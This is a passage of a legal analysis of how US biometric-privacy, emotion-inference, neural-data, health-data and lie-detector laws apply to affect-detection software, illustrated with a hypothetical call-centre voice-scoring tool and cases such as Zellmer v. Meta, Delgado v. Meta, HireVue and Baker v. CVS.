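BIPA doesn't ban such scans, but it requires a private company to publish a retention and destruction policy, give people written notice and obtain a written release. Employers can get the release easily, because section 10 allows one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". Getting a release from callers is harder, although the Act allows electronic signatures, which it defines to include an electronic sound or process. Pressing a key might be enough if the caller has also received the notice in writing.

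A company that skips these steps risks damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan is a separate violation. For a call centre with 200 agents who each take 12,500 calls a year, the theoretical minimum was then $2.5 billion. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports that on 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court extended the limit to earlier conduct. The same call centre now risks between $200,000 and $1 million.

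### Whether an identifier has to identify

Plaintiffs point out that the legislature wrote "used to identify" into the definition of biometric information but left it out of the list of biometric identifiers. On their reading, a scan of face geometry is a biometric identifier even if nobody could learn the person's name from it. Companies reply that a scan that cannot identify anyone is not an identifier. The Act's findings partly support the companies, since the Illinois General Assembly was concerned about people avoiding "biometric identifier-facilitated transactions", such as paying by fingerprint, where the scan is meant to establish who is paying.

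The leading decision in companies' favor is *Zellmer v. Meta* (17 June 2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software turned each face into a "face signature", a string of numbers, and suggested whom to tag by comparing it with templates of users, which did not include one for Zellmer.

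The Ninth Circuit held that a biometric identifier "must be a feature that can identify a person", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Scope and contours of BIPA biometric identifiers and information*. Under this reading, BIPA does not cover a scan of face geometry that cannot identify a person, even though the statute lists scans of face geometry as biometric identifiers. Perkins Coie's *Biometric Identifiers Must Identify* predicted that the opinion would be influential. But the court ruled after both sides had exchanged evidence, and it limited its conclusion about face signatures to "the record before us", according to MediaPost's *Court Sides With Meta In Biometric Privacy Battle Over 'Face Signatures'*.

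A federal court in Illinois reached a similar result in *Martell v. X Corp.* before considering evidence. X looked for nude images with PhotoDNA, a program that gave every uploaded picture a digital signature, or hash. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024) explains that the judge dismissed the claim because the program did not perform facial recognition and nobody could re-identify the plaintiff from the hash. The case was fairly easy because a hash represents the whole picture, whether or not it shows a person.

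Apps that show customers how a lipstick would look on them are technically closer to affect detection, because they track facial movements without recognising anyone. Duane Morris (2024) found that courts had gone "both ways" on motions to dismiss lawsuits over these apps, depending on whether they thought the app captured enough facial geometry to be unique to a person.

In *Delgado v. Meta*, Judge Susan Illston applied the test from *Zellmer* to voices and denied Meta summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she issued the decision in May 2026 and unsealed it in June. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, had dictated messages, sent recordings and made calls through Facebook's Messenger. Meta argued that BIPA doesn't cover mere recordings and that it had never used hers to identify her.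 Illston's central point, quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, was that "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate likely matches, so the case must go to trial unless the parties settle.

An earlier order in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, raises the question of how broadly to read "could." Meta objected that Delgado was asking whether it owned technology that could create new, identifying data from her recordings. Judge Illston ordered Meta to answer but left the legal question for later. If owning such software were enough, any company that keeps recordings and uses speaker recognition somewhere in its business might hold voiceprints of everyone it has recorded. In her 2026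 ruling, she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that she also refused Meta an immediate appeal in July, reasoning that *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard.

Neither California ruling binds the courts in Illinois. The Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts there, did not settle the question when it decided *G.T. v. Samsung* in August 2026. According to Duane Morris, the trial judge had dismissed that case partly because Samsung could not use the data to identify anyone. The appeals court affirmed the dismissal on another ground. It assumed without deciding that the face templates were covered, according to a footnote in Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026).

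### Cameras that watch truck drivers

Lytx, which sells cameras for truck cabs, makes almost exactly the measurement claim when it says its software "detects driving behaviors, not the identity of a driver". Drivers sued over its DriveCam, which films the cab and uses machine vision to detect eating, texting and other distractions. Their *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that the camera scans the driver's face geometry and feeds the data points into algorithms that determine what the driver is doing.

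Lytx asked the court to dismiss the case because the drivers had not alleged that anyone used the data to identify them. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel refused in June 2023, holding that BIPA does not require such an allegation. The law firm Troutman read too much into the decision when it took it as a sign that the Act leaves companies hardly any technical defences. The judge decided only that the case could proceed, and *Zellmer* came a year later.

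The parties then settled for $4.25 million, and the court approved the settlement on 25 July 2025, according to Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025). The *Final Approval Order* (2025) defines the class as drivers in Illinois for whom the software "was used to predict distracted driving behaviors" between October 2016 and January 2025. Drivers therefore qualified because the software had assessed their behaviour, whether or not it had identified them. The settlement did not establish that Lytx broke the law, and Lytx still denies collecting facial geometry.

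A trial could have tested that denial. Software can detect texting by measuring the angle of the driver's head from points on the face, or by finding a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand. The fleet manager would see the same alert either way, but only the head-angle method needs anything like a scan of the face.

Cases against Samsara, a competitor, are less useful for judging the measurement claim. National Law Review's *DashCam Developer Insulated From BIPA Liability* (2022) describes a "Camera ID" function in Samsara's AI dash camera that allegedly scans the driver's face to record who is at the wheel, so the company can hardly argue that its cameras only observe behaviour. In July 2022 a federal judge let a driver, David Karling, pursue his claim over the camera, which allegedly scanned drivers' faces automatically, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss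 Biometric Claims*. That November, an Illinois state judge dismissed Samsara from a similar suit.

Judges have continued to let drivers' claims proceed since *Zellmer*. Bloomberg Law's *HMD Trucking Worker Advances Lawsuit Over Face-Scan Collection* (2025) reports that on 30 May 2025 Judge Manish Shah let a suit over HMD Trucking's driver-monitoring system proceed. He found that the driver had adequately alleged the collection of "biometric information", the term whose definition requires identification. The driver still had to prove that the system identified anyone.

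### A drive-through order and a video interview

*Carpenter v. McDonald's* is the case most similar to version A of the call-centre tool, which reports pitch and loudness. McDonald's had tested a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. According to *Class Action Claims McDonald's Collected Ill. Drive-Through Customers' Voiceprints Without Consent*, the complaint alleged that the assistant measured pitch, volume and duration and worked out the customer's age, gender and accent. It also alleged that the assistant recognised returning customers by their voices and licence plates.

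In January 2022 the court let the voiceprint claim proceed because the complaint described software that analysed voices mechanically and in a measurable way. At that stage, calling the process a measurement would have supported the plaintiff's case. McDonald's later asked for summary judgment and distinguished speech recognition, which establishes what someone said, from speaker recognition, which establishes who said it. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2023), the company wrote that both sides now agreed it had not identified the plaintiff when he ordered at its Lombard restaurant.

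No judge ruled on that argument. Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023), an account by the company's lawyers, states that the parties agreed to end the case shortly after the motion. The customer may have concluded that he would lose, but whether pitch, volume and duration count as a voiceprint remains undecided.

In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, job applicants alleged that HireVue's software for recorded interviews drew "thousands of data points" from each video to assess cognitive ability, personality and emotional intelligence. According to the original complaint, facial expressions could make up 29% of a candidate's score.

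In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (Northern District of Illinois, 26 February 2024), HireVue argued that its facial scans were not biometric identifiers. Judge Jeremy Daniel answered that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lists face geometry and that the applicants had alleged HireVue collected it. He did not consider a HireVue executive's statement that only one of the six applicants had interviewed with the assessment software, because at that stage a judge must accept the complaint's factual claims as true.

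Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform* reads the decision as rejecting the argument that scans fall outside BIPA if nobody uses them to identify people. The order supports that reading less strongly than it seems to, because the complaint alleged identification as well as assessment. The judge quoted its allegation that HireVue used the technology "to identify and assess candidates". HireVue lost a second motion to dismiss in November 2025, and the parties jointly ended the case two months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). This case also ended without a decision on the merits.

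### Who controls the data

A vendor can also argue that it never had the data. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, the Gallery app on Samsung's phones made templates of the faces in users' photographs and grouped pictures of the same person. The Seventh Circuit held that a company possesses, collects or captures biometric data only if it has some control over the data. The templates stayed on users' devices, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that Samsung could access or use them. According to Mayer Brown, the court compared Samsung to a company that sells an optical drawing aid called a camera lucida but doesn't control the portraits its customers draw.

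The same reasoning helped Hyundai in a case about a system that checks whether drivers are paying attention. A federal judge dismissed a customer's claim in May 2025 because she had not alleged that Hyundai could access the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hyundai Defeats Privacy Suit Over Driver Alertness System Data* (2025). She appealed, and Bloomberg Government's *Hyundai Biometric Privacy Case Meets Skeptical Seventh Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges asked her lawyer tough questions in February.

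*Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports a ruling of 30 September 2026 that faceprints in the cloud count as Apple's even though they are encrypted. *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (Holland, 2026) reports that the judge decertified one of the three classes but largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial.

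Under these cases, changing how an affect-detection tool actually works can help a defendant. Suppose the call-centre tool computes a detailed profile of the agent's voice inside her headset, erases it immediately and sends out only "frustrated 0.82". The vendor could then argue that it never controlled a voiceprint. The employer's position is less certain, because it owns the headset and decides when agents wear it.

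BIPA exempts financial institutions that are subject to federal financial privacy rules, so some call centres fall outside it. In *Cisneros v. Nuance*, the Seventh Circuit held on 28 August 2026 that a contractor supplying voice identification to a financial planning firm was also exempt, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). A Chicago bank that ranked its callers by anger, as Budapest Bank did, would probably be exempt from BIPA.

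### Texas, Washington and the general privacy laws

Illinois, Texas and Washington have separate biometric statutes, and more than 20 states protect biometric data through comprehensive privacy laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math* (2026). Most of these laws cover less affect detection than Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), because identification is part of how they define biometric data.

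| Law | What decides coverage | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A closed list; courts disagree on whether the item must be able to identify | Individuals |
| Texas | Nearly the same list, with a "record" of hand or face geometry | Attorney general |
| Washington's biometric statute | Automatic measurements that a company uses to identify a specific person | Attorney general |
| Colorado | Data that a company could process to identify someone uniquely | Attorney general and district attorneys |
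| California | Characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish identity | Attorney general and the state privacy agency |

The Texas list leaves room for the same dispute as in Illinois, but individuals cannot sue, so few courts have had to consider it. The state can sue, and Meta paid it $1.4 billion in 2024, as Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) notes in a new suit over voiceprints. An amendment in force since January 2026 exempts developing, training and offering AI systems unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. This helps vendors of emotion inference considerably, but it less clearly protects employers that run the system on their staff, since the exemption does not plainly mention use.

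Washington's biometric statute is the most favourable to vendors. It covers only data used to identify a person, and it excludes photographs, video and audio recordings and any data generated from them. Software that scores recorded calls uses such data. The state's later My Health My Data Act includes biometric data in its broad definition of consumer health data, as BCLP's *US Biometric Laws and Pending Legislation Tracker* notes, but the act does not protect people in their role as employees.

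Colorado's privacy law includes both definitions disputed in Illinois. A "biometric identifier" is data that could identify someone, while "biometric data" are identifiers that a company uses or intends to use for identification. The state added detailed rules on both in 2024, including deletion requirements that in part go further than BIPA's, according to Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026). Unlike the rest of the law, these rules also apply to employers. Most comprehensive state privacy laws exempt employees' data, and California's is the main exception.

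California's definition also covers typing and walking rhythms, and health or exercise data that contain identifying information. It includes more characteristics than the Illinois list but, unlike that list, applies only when the business uses them, or intends to use them, to establish identity. A wristband that records an agent's heartbeat to estimate stress measures a covered characteristic but usually does not meet the identity requirement.

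### The exemption for mathematical representations

Two Illinois bills from 2025, HB 2838 and HB 3667, would exclude from the definition of "biometric identifier" any information that a company has "captured and converted to a mathematical representation", according to BCLP's summary. They would also exempt biometric time clocks. In September 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum described an exemption, under consideration in legislatures across the country, that has revived the debate about what counts as biometric data.

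Illinois has not adopted the exemption. Section 10, last amended in August 2024, contains no similar exemption. Bills that do not pass before the two-year session ends in January 2027 will lapse.

Removing the numerical template from the list of biometric identifiers would also narrow BIPA's definition of biometric information. That definition covers converted data but excludes anything derived from items that are not biometric identifiers, so data derived from the template would no longer be covered.

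Supporters of the exemption argue that a thief can do less with a list of numbers than with a photograph of a face, because the thief usually cannot reconstruct the face from the numbers and may not be able to use them in another company's system. Employers also argue that they have had to pay large sums under BIPA over fingerprint clocks that kept only templates and harmed nobody.

An exemption for all mathematical representations would exclude the data that make facial recognition possible, because biometric systems recognise people by comparing numbers. Each of Apple's faceprints consists of 128 numbers. In a simplified example with three, one photograph of a woman might give (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), another (0.21, 0.68, 0.12), and a photograph of her colleague (0.60, 0.10, 0.50). The distance between two points is the square root of the summed squared differences. It is 0.03 for the two pictures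 of the woman and about 0.82 between her first picture and her colleague's. Nobody could draw her face from these numbers, but a program can use them to tell that two of the pictures show the same person.

A narrower exemption could cover only numbers that cannot identify anyone, such as a bare pitch value but not a faceprint. It would codify the holding of *Zellmer*. A broad exemption for all mathematical representations would help vendors of affect detection more than any relabeling, because it would cover every output they sell, including "frustrated 0.82".

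### The call-centre tool under BIPA

The names of the three outputs make almost no difference in Illinois, because BIPA regulates what the software extracts from the agent's voice to produce them. Even a product that displays a single number can contain a "voiceprint", which the Act does not define.

If version A computes only pitch and loudness, it has a good defence under *Zellmer*, because thousands of people speak at 244 vibrations per second. An agent might cite *Delgado* to argue that the call centre can link the recording to her through her login. Barnes & Thornburg warn employers that such links may be enough. The better view is that the voice itself must make identification possible, because otherwise any recording with a name on the file would be a voiceprint.

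Versions B and C are riskier if they use a neural network, which may compute hundreds of detailed internal values about the voice before producing "vocal tension 0.8" or "frustrated 0.82". A plaintiff's expert could test those values on recordings of 200 agents. If the values match a new recording to the right agent 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% by guessing, the vendor can hardly argue that they cannot identify anyone. In the same test, a "frustrated" score calculated from pitch and loudness with a simple formula would reveal little about which agent was speaking. A product that reports frustration this way could therefore carry less risk under BIPA than a neural network that reports only vocal tension.

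Version A can also become riskier if it starts identifying agents by voice. "Pitch up 22%" compares the agent with her own average, which the software selects using her login. If several agents share a workstation and the maker adds speaker recognition, the tool needs a stored voice profile for each of them. Those profiles are voiceprints on any reading of the Act, so the call centre would need a written release from every agent, even if the tool still displayed only pitch and loudness.

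## US laws aimed at emotion, bodily measurement or lie detection

The Illinois biometric statute regulates what software extracts from a face or voice, whatever the maker calls the result. Other US laws depend on what the result describes or its intended use. A vendor's claim that its product only takes measurements may keep the product outside a law about emotions but bring it under a law about measurement.

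| Trigger | Law | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | California's AB 1883, on workplace tools | "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" |
| Emotion | Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy | "detect emotions or mental states" |
| Measurement of the body | California's privacy regulations | "physical or biological identification or profiling" |
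| Measurement of the nervous system | California's neural-data amendment | "not inferred from nonneural information" |
| Inference about health | Washington's My Health My Data Act | "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" |
| Purpose of judging honesty | Massachusetts's lie-detector statute | "the detection of deception" |

### California's ban on emotion inference at work

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. The text sets no start date. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so the ban will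 probably apply from 1 January 2027.

The ban clearly covers Version C of the call-centre tool, which outputs "frustrated 0.82". A disclaimer about accuracy would not exempt it, because the ban applies to inaccurate predictions too.

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the ban as covering predictions made from biometric data. The enacted text is not limited to biometric data. It defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviours by means other than direct observation by a person. California's ban would therefore cover software that infers stress from chat messages, like the Italian start-up Myndoor's, although the European Commission leaves inference from typed words outside the EU's workplace ban.

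The word "for" matters most for version A, which reports only pitch and loudness. It is unclear whether a supervisor who infers anger from a lawful measurement violates the EU ban. AB 1883 ties the forbidden purpose to the employer's use of the tool. If the call centre buys version A to find out who lost her temper, it is using the tool for recognising an emotional state, even though the software never labels one.

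The employer has a better defence if the software is simple. AB 1883 covers only tools that use artificial intelligence, which it defines much as the EU does, so a program that computes pitch by a fixed formula arguably falls outside it. Replacing a neural network with that formula would change the product and not just its name, but the supervisor could still guess at the agents' moods.

AB 1883 does not define "emotional state" and, unlike the EU rules, does not exclude readily apparent expressions or physical states such as fatigue. A score such as "vocal tension 0.8" may or may not count as an emotional state. A court would probably look at how the maker trained the scoring model and what managers did with the score, because the statute offers little other guidance.

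Early drafts of the bill were broader and would have prohibited, with some exceptions, tools that incorporated facial, gait or emotion recognition technology. A gait sensor could have been illegal whatever it reported. In its April 2026 analysis of one of these drafts, *AB 1883* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that workers should not have to trade privacy for a job. Employers objected that the language would also cover ordinary security cameras and systems that detect tired or distracted drivers (Rosanes, 2026, *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*). The legislature dropped the list of technologies and kept the restriction on inference, which leaves vendors more room to say that they only measure.

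It also added a safety clause that lawyers can read in two ways. Employers may still use such tools "to ensure safety", or otherwise if the tool does neither of the forbidden things. The word "otherwise" suggests that a safety purpose excuses even emotion inference, which would let a warehouse scan forklift drivers for anger. Rosanes reads the bill more strictly, as allowing safety tools only if they do neither of the forbidden things. The clause has none of the conditions on necessity and duration that the European Commission attaches to the EU's safety exception.

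The ban protects employees, defined as people employed by an employer, so a company may still analyse job applicants' emotions under this law. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the call centre scores only the callers' voices and ranks its agents by how satisfied the callers sounded. The agents could argue that the employer is using the tool on them to recognise somebody's emotions, since the ban refers to "an individual's" emotional state rather than an employee's, and their calls are employee communications. A court might answer that the words "on employees" mean the emotions must be the employees' own.

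Only the employer violates AB 1883, so a vendor may sell the tool in California without breaking that law. The premise that the customer draws the conclusions therefore fully protects the vendor under AB 1883 but does not protect the employer. The EU, by contrast, prohibits both the sale and the use.

The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the statute does not specify whether each scored call is a separate violation. For 200 agents who take 12,500 calls each, the maximum is $100,000 if each agent counts as one violation and $1.25 billion if each call does. The California Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the ban. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, Senate amendments struck employees' right to sue, but one sentence in the final text still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty. An employment lawyer quoted by Rosanes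 thought that workers might bring claims on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act.

Newsom signed three other workplace laws the same day, and one of them, SB 947, limits how employers use any score, whatever its label. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that it bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. When employers rely primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. Wiley says the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A call centre that avoided AB 1883 by using version A would still need someone to listen to the calls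 before it warned an agent for raising her voice.

### Emotion detection in therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, addresses emotion detection in the narrower setting of therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for support such as preparing notes. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

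The term "mental states" closes a gap that remains in AB 1883. A session tool that scores a client's "engagement" or "openness" might not report an emotion, but engagement is a mental state in any ordinary sense. The vendor would have to show that its score describes only conduct, such as how long the client spoke.

The Act prohibits the tool even if a therapist checks its results. It allows AI to draft treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them, but makes no such exception for detecting emotions. The legislature evidently thought that review could correct a bad plan but not a misreading of a client's feelings. That judgment is debatable, because a therapist sitting opposite the client is unusually well placed to notice that a score of "calm 0.9" is wrong. However, she may also start to doubt her own impression once a score contradicts it.

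A transcript program that counts pauses and marks interruptions is probably lawful. If the program adds "client sounded anxious", the therapist is letting it detect an emotion, even if the remark is called a note for the file.

### Rules that use the word "measurement"

California's privacy regulations come closest to directly addressing the vendor's claim that its product measures signals. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) proposed them in November 2024, defining physical or biological identification or profiling as identifying or profiling someone through "automated measurements or analysis" of bodily characteristics or of the body. Its examples included vocal intonation, facial expression and gesture. A maker who described version A as an automated measurement of the voice would have used the definition's own wording.

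The CPPA (2025) explains that it modified this definition before adopting the final rules, so the proposal is only a guide to the wording now in force. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, a company needs a risk assessment if it processes personal information to train emotion-recognition technology, or other technology that "conducts physical or biological identification or profiling of a consumer". Because this trigger concerns training, the term has a narrower effect here than its breadth suggests. A vendor that fits a "vocal tension" model to recordings of Californian agents meets the trigger whether it describes the model as inferring emotion or measuring a signal. A vendor that computes pitch by a formula trains nothing, so it does not meet this trigger.

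A business must also conduct a risk assessment when it uses automated processing to infer certain traits from systematic observation of people acting as employees or job applicants. The regulations list ability and performance at work among these traits. The call centre's ranking is an inference about performance even if it is based entirely on loudness, so avoiding emotion words does not exempt the employer from this requirement.

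The consequences are much milder than a ban. FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) explains that the business must complete the assessment before it starts the activity, regularly submit information about its assessments to the agency, and provide the full report on demand. For activities already under way before 2026, the assessment is due by the end of 2027. The assessment still makes relabelling harder because, under the regulations, the purpose cannot be stated in generic terms such as "to improve our services". A call centre that writes "to measure vocal tension" must also explain why it is measuring it.

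Stricter duties apply when automated technology makes a significant decision about someone, including decisions about pay or dismissal. These duties include notice before use and, in many cases, a right to opt out. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. These duties are easier to escape. National Law Review explains that the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. If a supervisor really reviews the ranking before awarding bonuses, these duties don't apply to the tool.

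Using a fixed formula does not exempt a system from California's privacy regulations. The CPPA reports that it deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence" as unnecessary. The remaining definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation for the decisions the regulations cover. The argument that arithmetic on pitch isn't AI, which may work under AB 1883, is therefore irrelevant to the privacy regulations.

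### Brain signals and heartbeats

California also made neural data sensitive personal information from 1 January 2025. The term means information generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and "not inferred from nonneural information". AB 1883 uses the same definition for employees. Both laws cover the measurement itself, so an employer who makes staff wear AI-equipped headbands that record brain activity breaks AB 1883 even if nobody infers anything from the recordings. A headband maker that says it only measures brain activity comes close to admitting that it collects neural data.

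The same definition excludes the call-centre tool's frustration score, because the score is computed from pitch, a property of sound, and is therefore an inference from non-neural information. Horiuchi illustrates the problem with two employers who receive the same score marking an applicant as emotionally unstable. One score comes from a wearable that records neural signals and the other from the applicant's writing and old online posts. Only the first is neural data, though the applicant loses the job either way. Horiuchi grants that a rule based on the source has advantages, since companies and regulators can tell fairly easily whether a device records nerve activity, and some such devices are invasive or hard to refuse.

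Even this is less clear than it looks when applied to a wristband. The gaps between heartbeats vary partly because nerves speed up and slow down the heart, and sweat glands respond to nerves as well. A maker could say that its wristband records the pulse and infers nervous activity from it, which would keep the data outside the definition. But if its advertisement promises to show "how your nervous system is coping", a regulator can cite that promise against this argument. Connecticut avoided some of this difficulty by limiting its definition to the central nervous system, which excludes wristbands.

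The privacy statute, unlike AB 1883, is somewhat more lenient when a business does not make inferences. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but that right does not cover information the business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics" about them. The maker of a headband that only displays brain waves could refuse such a request on this ground, but it could not do so once it added a focus score.

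In Colorado, a company that defends emotion inference as measurement usually also has to claim that it identifies nobody. The state's 2024 amendment protects neural data as a form of "biological data", which are covered only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, "for identification purposes". Colorado's definition of neural data does not exclude inferences from other sources, but this matters little to a company whose wristband estimates stress under the wearer's own account name, because the company already knows who she is and does not need her heartbeat to identify her. Read literally, the amendment leaves out most of the emotional profiling that made people worry about neural data.

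### Health information derived from other data

Washington's My Health My Data Act protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health. It expressly includes information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for instance by machine learning, so a company cannot avoid the Act by showing that its source data was not about health. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that used shoppers' ordinary purchases to assign them a pregnancy score, which counts as health data.

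Suppose a bank scores the emotions of callers in Washington from their voices. A score of "Frustrated 0.82" after a long wait contains no information about the caller's health. But if the bank keeps the scores for months and uses them to flag some customers as probably depressed, it has derived health information from their calls. Renaming the flag "low resilience" would not take the data outside the Act if the bank still treats those customers as ill, because the Act covers data that a company processes to associate a consumer with a health condition.

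The measurement claim hurts wearable makers here, as it does under the GDPR. The Act also lists bodily functions and vital signs, so a company that says it only records heart rate and doesn't infer stress admits to collecting a vital sign. It then needs the wearer's consent to collect the reading, unless the collection is necessary for the product she asked for.

Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they must show an injury to their business or property. People acting as employees are not consumers under the Act, so it protects the bank's callers but not its agents.

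### The polygraph as a measuring instrument

Lie-detector laws are the oldest of these rules, and they show most directly that a machine can be regulated even if it only measures. A traditional polygraph records breathing, heart activity and skin conductance on a chart, and an examiner reads the chart and forms an opinion about whether the person lied. The polygraph is therefore equivalent to version A of the call-centre tool, yet legislatures banned it from most private hiring.

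The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 defines a lie detector partly by its use. The term includes a polygraph, a "voice stress analyzer" and any similar device whose results are used "for the purpose of rendering a diagnostic opinion" about a person's honesty, even if the examiner forms that opinion rather than the device. Most private employers may not require, request or suggest such a test. There are exceptions, such as for theft investigations, but they allow only polygraphs, so an employer cannot rely on them to test voices.

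Suppose a customer accuses an agent of swearing at him, and she denies it. Her supervisor interviews her with version B switched on and watches the tension score as she answers. He is now using the tool that ranked her last week as a voice stress analyser, and he has very probably broken federal law. If he had used the score only to judge whether she sounded pleasant to customers, the Act would not apply, because he would not have been judging her honesty.

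Massachusetts goes further than the 1988 Act, which federal regulations interpret as excluding written honesty tests. The Massachusetts statute covers a polygraph "or any other device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" if an examiner uses or interprets the results to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or give a diagnostic opinion on honesty. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the statute by discarding the recording and scoring the transcript, although doing so may take the software outside the AI Act's definition of biometric data.

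Section 637.3 of California's Penal Code, which applies to everyone and not only to employers, forbids using a system that examines or records "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to determine whether a person's statements are true or false, unless that person has given express written consent in advance. Anyone injured can sue for $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. An insurer that ran version B on claimants to decide whom to believe would need written consent from each of them before the call. Suppliers have sold such software as "voice risk analysis", but if a high risk score means that the insurer should doubt the claimant, the purpose is still to test whether her statements are true.

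Lie-detection laws don't cover most affect detection, which infers states such as fear, frustration and boredom rather than honesty. A tool that ranks agents by tone of voice falls outside these laws unless someone uses it to detect lies.

### *Baker v. CVS*

Brendan Baker, a Massachusetts job applicant, tested how far the old statute applies to modern software. CVS, the pharmacy chain, had asked him to record interview answers on HireVue, a platform that employers use to screen candidates. According to his complaint, some questions concerned integrity, and software then analysed applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and voices and gave each applicant an employability score. He alleged that the score reflected traits such as conscientiousness, responsibility and a sense of honour. He also cited HireVue's marketing, which promoted video interviews as a way to screen out applicants who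 embellish.

Baker argued that this made the interview a lie-detector test. Massachusetts also requires job applications to carry a notice that such tests are unlawful, and he said CVS's application did not have one.

CVS asked the federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case, arguing that a missing notice had done Baker no real harm and that the statute did not let individuals sue over the notice. Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments in February 2024. Baker alleged that he had taken a test without information about his rights that the legislature wanted applicants to have, and this was enough for the claim to continue.

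The judge did not decide whether HireVue's software was a lie detector. The parties settled privately later that year, before any trial, so no court has said whether scoring "integrity" from a face is the detection of deception. CVS could have argued that integrity is a general trait, and that rating it differs from judging whether a particular answer is true. That argument would have been reasonable under the words "detection of deception" but weaker under the statute's last clause, which covers a diagnostic opinion "regarding the honesty of an individual". Integrity and honesty mean nearly the same thing, and the clause does not require a particular lie.

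Baker's case was strongest where it quoted HireVue's marketing. He could use the company's public web pages to allege the forbidden purpose, so he didn't first have to find out what the model predicted.

### HireVue and the law on deception

HireVue had already faced a complaint about how it described its software. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the company. HireVue had said publicly that it did not use facial recognition. EPIC called this deceptive because the software analysed applicants' faces. It pointed out that FTC staff, in a 2012 report, had used "facial recognition" to cover technology that predicts expressions or emotions from facial geometry as well as technology that identifies people.

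HireVue could fairly have replied that detecting a face differs from recognising one, a distinction the São Paulo metro operator and the Canadian property company also relied on. But that distinction, though technically correct, does not settle a deception case. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. An applicant who reads "no facial recognition" may well conclude that her face is not being analysed, and might have asked for a telephone interview had she known it was.

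The FTC never announced a case against HireVue. In January 2021 the company said it had stopped including facial analysis in new assessments because advances in language analysis meant that visual data added little. It continued to assess what applicants said. This change to the product removed the kind of face scan at issue in *Deyerler v. HireVue*, a later Illinois suit over interviews held before the change. It would not by itself defeat a claim like Baker's, because the Massachusetts statute also covers written examinations.

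A vendor that describes one product in two conflicting ways risks breaking deception law. Suppose the maker of version B tells employers that its score "spots frustrated agents early" and tells agents that the software "measures vocal tension and does not analyse emotions". The statement to agents is false if the model predicts ratings of frustration. If the model measures only effort in the larynx, the claim to employers is false, or at least unsupported, because sellers need a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. The FTC could use either description as evidence against the other. A disclaimer deep in the documentation would rarely help, since the agency looks at the overall impression.

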